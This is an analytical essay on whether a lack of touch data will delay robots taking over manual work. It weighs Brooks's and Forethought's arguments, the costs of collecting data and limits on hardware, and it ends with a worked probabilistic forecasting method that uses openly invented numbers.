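Brooks makes the best case for a long wait. He wrote in 2025 that expecting humanoids to match people at manual jobs, and at lower cost, "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking". He argues that basic research on touch has to come first, that good laboratory robots would take years after that, and that useful products would take years more. Spending heavily on products can't make up for missing research.

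In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks didn't become the dominant method for labelling images until 2012. For touch, part of that wait is already over, because the robots that improved with touch in the 2026 experiments used existing sensors. Developers can therefore benefit from touch without a complete theory of it.

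*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the newsletter itcanthink, makes the case that the delay depends on money. It aims for 2 trillion tokens, about as much as the language model Llama 2 learned from, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot would then need

2 × 10^12 / (10 × 31,557,600) ≈ 6,300 years.

No robot does something new every second of the day, so the post multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. The post then divides by ten because simulation can supply some of the data, and by ten again because human video can too. This leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

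The last step is too generous. If every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the fleet needs about 3.3 years, which is still short. According to the post, though, the hard part may turn out to be the contact between the gripper and the object, which would require more data from real robots. If simulation and video didn't help at all, 1,000 robots would need the full 70 years and 10,000 robots would need seven. So even on this view, the need for touch could make the time the fleet needs about 20 times longer.

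### Work done on a computer

An AI researcher writes code, runs experiments and reads the results, and none of this requires a sense of touch. The work also happens inside AI companies, which, as Forethought points out, can study exactly where a model fails at their own research, then write tests and practice tasks to correct it. A lack of touch data is therefore no reason for a forecaster to lower the odds of automated AI research.

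Digital work can also lack other kinds of data. Forethought notes that code is abundant but that few records show good research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. It accepts that such shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more certain of a delay. He told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), that the need for data will definitely slow things down, because AI needs data to master the process of researching new models.

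Early evidence supports some of this caution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended tasks. But the agents will get better, and nothing about the rejected papers suggests that the agents would have written better ones with a sensor.

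### Forethought's argument from better learning algorithms

Forethought's argument of September 2026 starts with AI research and ends with physical jobs. It depends on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI takes over AI research and improves AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. The argument runs as follows:

1. Today's training methods need enormous amounts of data. With them, automating the whole economy might take millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect.
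2. AI research itself needs little data from the physical world, so AI can automate it first.
3. The automated researchers will develop a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, or less.
4. Trained networks transfer badly to new subjects, but learning algorithms transfer well. An algorithm developed on digital tasks will therefore also learn physical ones.
5. People can record enough examples of most jobs within a few months.
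6. In competitive industries, AI will therefore learn to do most work within about a year of the explosion.

The most original part of the argument is its distinction between networks and the algorithms that train them. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can train another network to master Go. Most chatbots use the Transformer, a type of network that engineers designed for text and that later worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory. Forethought adds that companies have an advantage over evolution because they can deliberately test whether an algorithm works in new domains. They could develop one on coding and mathematics, try it on World of Warcraft and accounting software, and keep whatever also works there.

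This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI trained on text and video must fail in kitchens. But in each example, the learner had access to the information it needed. AlphaZero could play millions of games under the exact rules of Go, and Transformers learned about sound from recordings of sound. A better algorithm would need fewer recordings of touch, but it couldn't work out from a video how slippery a particular glass was.

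### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. The sum is right:

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years.

These are working years of 1,800 hours each, so they total about 600,000 hours of recordings, more than Generalist AI had collected for all purposes by April 2026.

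The price of collecting the missing data seems manageable. *Ten Yuan an Hour, She Sells Herself to Robots* (Yi, 2026) found that data recorded with portable devices sells in China for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and teleoperated robot data for 500 to 1,000. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the 600,000 hours that Forethought assumes for one occupation would cost between $9 million and $26 million if recorded with portable devices. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and up to $26 billion. The Chinese retailer JD.com already plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people, which would be enough for about 17 occupations.

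Whether 300 years is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If a person needs three years to learn a trade, 300 years would be enough for a learner 100 times less efficient. But Forethought also says that today's language models train on between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If the same ratio applied to learning a trade, algorithms would have to become at least 1,000 times more efficient before 300 years was enough.

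That comparison is probably too harsh, because a model with general training needs much less data for each new task. In November 2026, Nvidia presented a robot model, GR00T 2, and tested it on 50 tasks the robot had never done. According to Huxiu, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% with five per task. The five demonstrations lasted less than three minutes in total. In another test, a robot learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time.

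GR00T 2 supports Forethought's conclusion even without an intelligence explosion, at least for jobs made up of short tasks. It first needed about 400,000 hours of human video and more than 30,000 hours of other recordings, so its efficiency came from earlier data as well as the algorithm. A task demonstrated in about half a minute is also very different from a trade in which the worker has to notice and repair unusual faults.

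Forethought gives no measurement showing that algorithms will reach human efficiency. It lists four possible routes: better training from scratch, learning from examples while working, training data that AI generates itself, and entirely new methods. It is unsure about the first because nobody knows how much training efficiency has improved for language models. A software intelligence explosion is also uncertain. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a rough estimate of the return on research effort that falls below 1 after allowing for limited computing power. At that level, software progress would slow down rather than accelerate. The post proposes experiments to find out how much of the past improvement in AI software came from better data.

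### What head cameras miss

A screen recording captures most of what an office worker does with a computer, but a head camera captures much less of what a seamstress does with cloth. Yi describes a garment worker in China who is paid extra to wear a camera while she sews. She judges by touch whether the fabric is lined up and adjusts her pressure, so even 300 years of sewing video could lack the touch information she uses to decide when to press harder.

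Force-sensing gloves would fill some of the gap, but the recordings behind LingBot-Touch amount to less than 1% of the 600,000 hours that Forethought's plan implies for one job. Companies would have to make and maintain many more gloves, and some workers would find them awkward. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate for recording office work but optimistic for manual work that depends on touch.

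Forethought could make a stronger case by relying on practice instead of recordings. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, a robot with touch sensors could watch the videos and then practise. If 1,000 robots practised at once and shared what they learned, they would collect 1,000 hours of touch data every hour. This would largely remove the need for recordings of human touch, but it would require robots with good hands and materials that someone is willing to waste.

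### Whether firms and workers will share

Forethought considers companies' refusal to share data a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record it. A company's private data may be what sets it apart from its competitors, and if an AI company trains on that data, the competitors can buy the resulting model. Forethought suggests two ways an AI company could still get the data. It could pay the firm more than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps in its own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Or it could train a separate model that only that firm may use, although learning would then be slower than if firms pooled their data. Forethought also argues that once one firm in an industry has automated, its rivals will find it hard to keep refusing.

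A footnote to the argument shows how the first reply could fail. Suppose three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of it because it controls something scarce. The two sellers share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned together before, so no pair gains by selling. A deal among all three is also unstable, because at least one company will get $3 or less and could get $4 by pulling out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. Exclusive models avoid the problem, so they are the more convincing reply.

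Firms already share recordings of simple manual work. In a textile factory in southern India, a woman packing aprons wore a camera without knowing why until a reporter told her, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). A start-up that pays gig workers for first-person video says its customers include three leading AI laboratories, as Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*. Firms have little reason to keep the method of packing an apron secret. They are more likely to refuse where their skill is their main asset, and these may also be the jobs with the most tacit knowledge. Workers could object too, and footage of the Indian factories caused public alarm in April 2026.

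Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects financial incentives to solve the problem. "The market economy will find a way," he told Transformer. That is plausible for any job with a large wage bill, but it gives forecasters little basis for estimating how long the negotiations will take.

### When factories and institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how trials could be made faster. If they are right, the year that Forethought allows between the explosion and the automation of most work is much too short, even if robots have all the touch data they need.

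Hardware supports a similar view. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and Denain and Rivière estimate that current output of the scarcest types would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories. Forethought could reply that very capable AI would run them better, but the AI would still have to wait for buildings and machine tools.

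Cost also matters, because a robot with perfect hands could still be too expensive to replace a worker. The woman packing aprons earns $90 a month, so the $20,000 price of one home robot on the market would cover more than 18 years of her wages.

These delays affect only some forecasts. A forecast that a laboratory robot will thread a needle by 2030 depends on data, algorithms and robot hands. A forecast that a million homes will have one also depends on gearboxes, prices and safety rules. Delays can also overlap. If touch data and new factories each take two years and companies start on both at once, the total is two years and the missing data adds nothing to it. If investors refuse to pay for factories until the robots work, the total is four years.

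### Four questions to ask about the task

A forecaster can turn these disagreements into four questions about a particular task and date.

1. **Does the task need the signal?** Experiments with and without touch are the best evidence, along with the success of operators who can't feel what the robot is holding. The answer can depend on small details. A manager at Objectways, an Indian data company, told NPR that a robot trained on steel plates might grip them hard without doing any harm, but would smash a ceramic plate with the same pressure.
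2. **Can another signal stand in?** Wrist cameras and motor currents reveal something about force. Simulation is a further candidate, and researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, according to Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*. But a team at the Allen Institute for AI, which trained a robot on 5,704 hours of simulated movement, left insertion and soft materials as unsolved problems, as Understanding AI reports in *robot startups are trying everything* (2026).
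3. **Can developers collect the signal by the date, and at what cost?** The forecaster needs the number of hours, the price per hour and a reason for somebody to pay. A common and expensive job will attract the money sooner than a rare one.
4. **Can somebody change the task to avoid the problem?** A household could buy steel plates. Amazon has people remove liquids before its robots handle the stock. The resolution criterion has to allow the change, though. Holson's rules, for example, did not let a robot use a tool to peel an orange.

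A yes to the second or fourth question has the same effect as a no to the first, because the robot can then manage without the missing data. This leaves three possibilities: the robot doesn't need the data, it needs the data and developers can collect it in time, or it needs the data and they can't. The forecaster estimates the probability of each possibility and the chance of success under it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

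### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we want to forecast whether a robot will be able to hand-wash a mixed load of dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen by a certain date. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't need touch data | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| It needs the data, and developers can collect it in time | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
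| It needs the data, and developers can't collect it in time | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.457 |

The forecast is about 46%. Ignoring the gap in the data would raise it to 70%, and treating the gap as a hard limit would lower it to 2%.

The chance of success is only 0.7 when touch is unnecessary, because the robot also needs good hands, planning and enough practice. It falls to 0.35 when touch is necessary and available, because developers would have less time to use the data and tasks that need touch tend to be harder in other ways. A forecaster who has already allowed for clumsy hands in these figures would count that problem twice by lowering the total for it again.

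The next table changes one input at a time. When one probability changes, the other two keep the same ratio to each other, and all three still add up to 1.

| Input | Range tried | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if developers collect the needed data | 0.15 to 0.55 | 36% to 56% | 20 points |
| Probability that the robot doesn't need the data | 0.2 to 0.6 | 38% to 54% | 16 points |
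| Success if the robot doesn't need the data | 0.5 to 0.9 | 38% to 54% | 16 points |
| Probability that developers can't collect needed data in time | 0 to 0.3 | 51% to 36% | 15 points |

With these numbers, the most important input is how well the robot would do once it had the touch data. Debates about touch seldom address this because they focus on whether robots need it. The 2026 experiments are a reason for caution about this input, since robots with touch still often failed at tasks they had practised. The remaining input, the chance of success when developers can't collect the data, hardly matters, because raising it from 0.02 to 0.1 adds less than one percentage point to the forecast.

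The forecast also depends on the date. If the date were much closer, developers might have time to collect the data in only two cases out of ten, and too little time in four. Even with the same chances of success, the forecast would fall to 36%. This judgement about timing could explain most of the disagreement between Brooks and the people who expect a short delay.

The method also shows how far new evidence should move a forecast. Suppose that a company tests a robot without touch sensors on a smaller washing-up job, and that such a robot would pass 60% of the time if touch is unnecessary for the full task but only 10% of the time if it is necessary. If the robot passes, the probability that touch is unnecessary rises from 0.4 to

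(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8,

and the forecast rises from 46% to 62%. If the robot fails, the probability drops to about 0.23 and the forecast to 39%. A pass moves the forecast about twice as far as a failure, because a robot without touch can fail for many other reasons.
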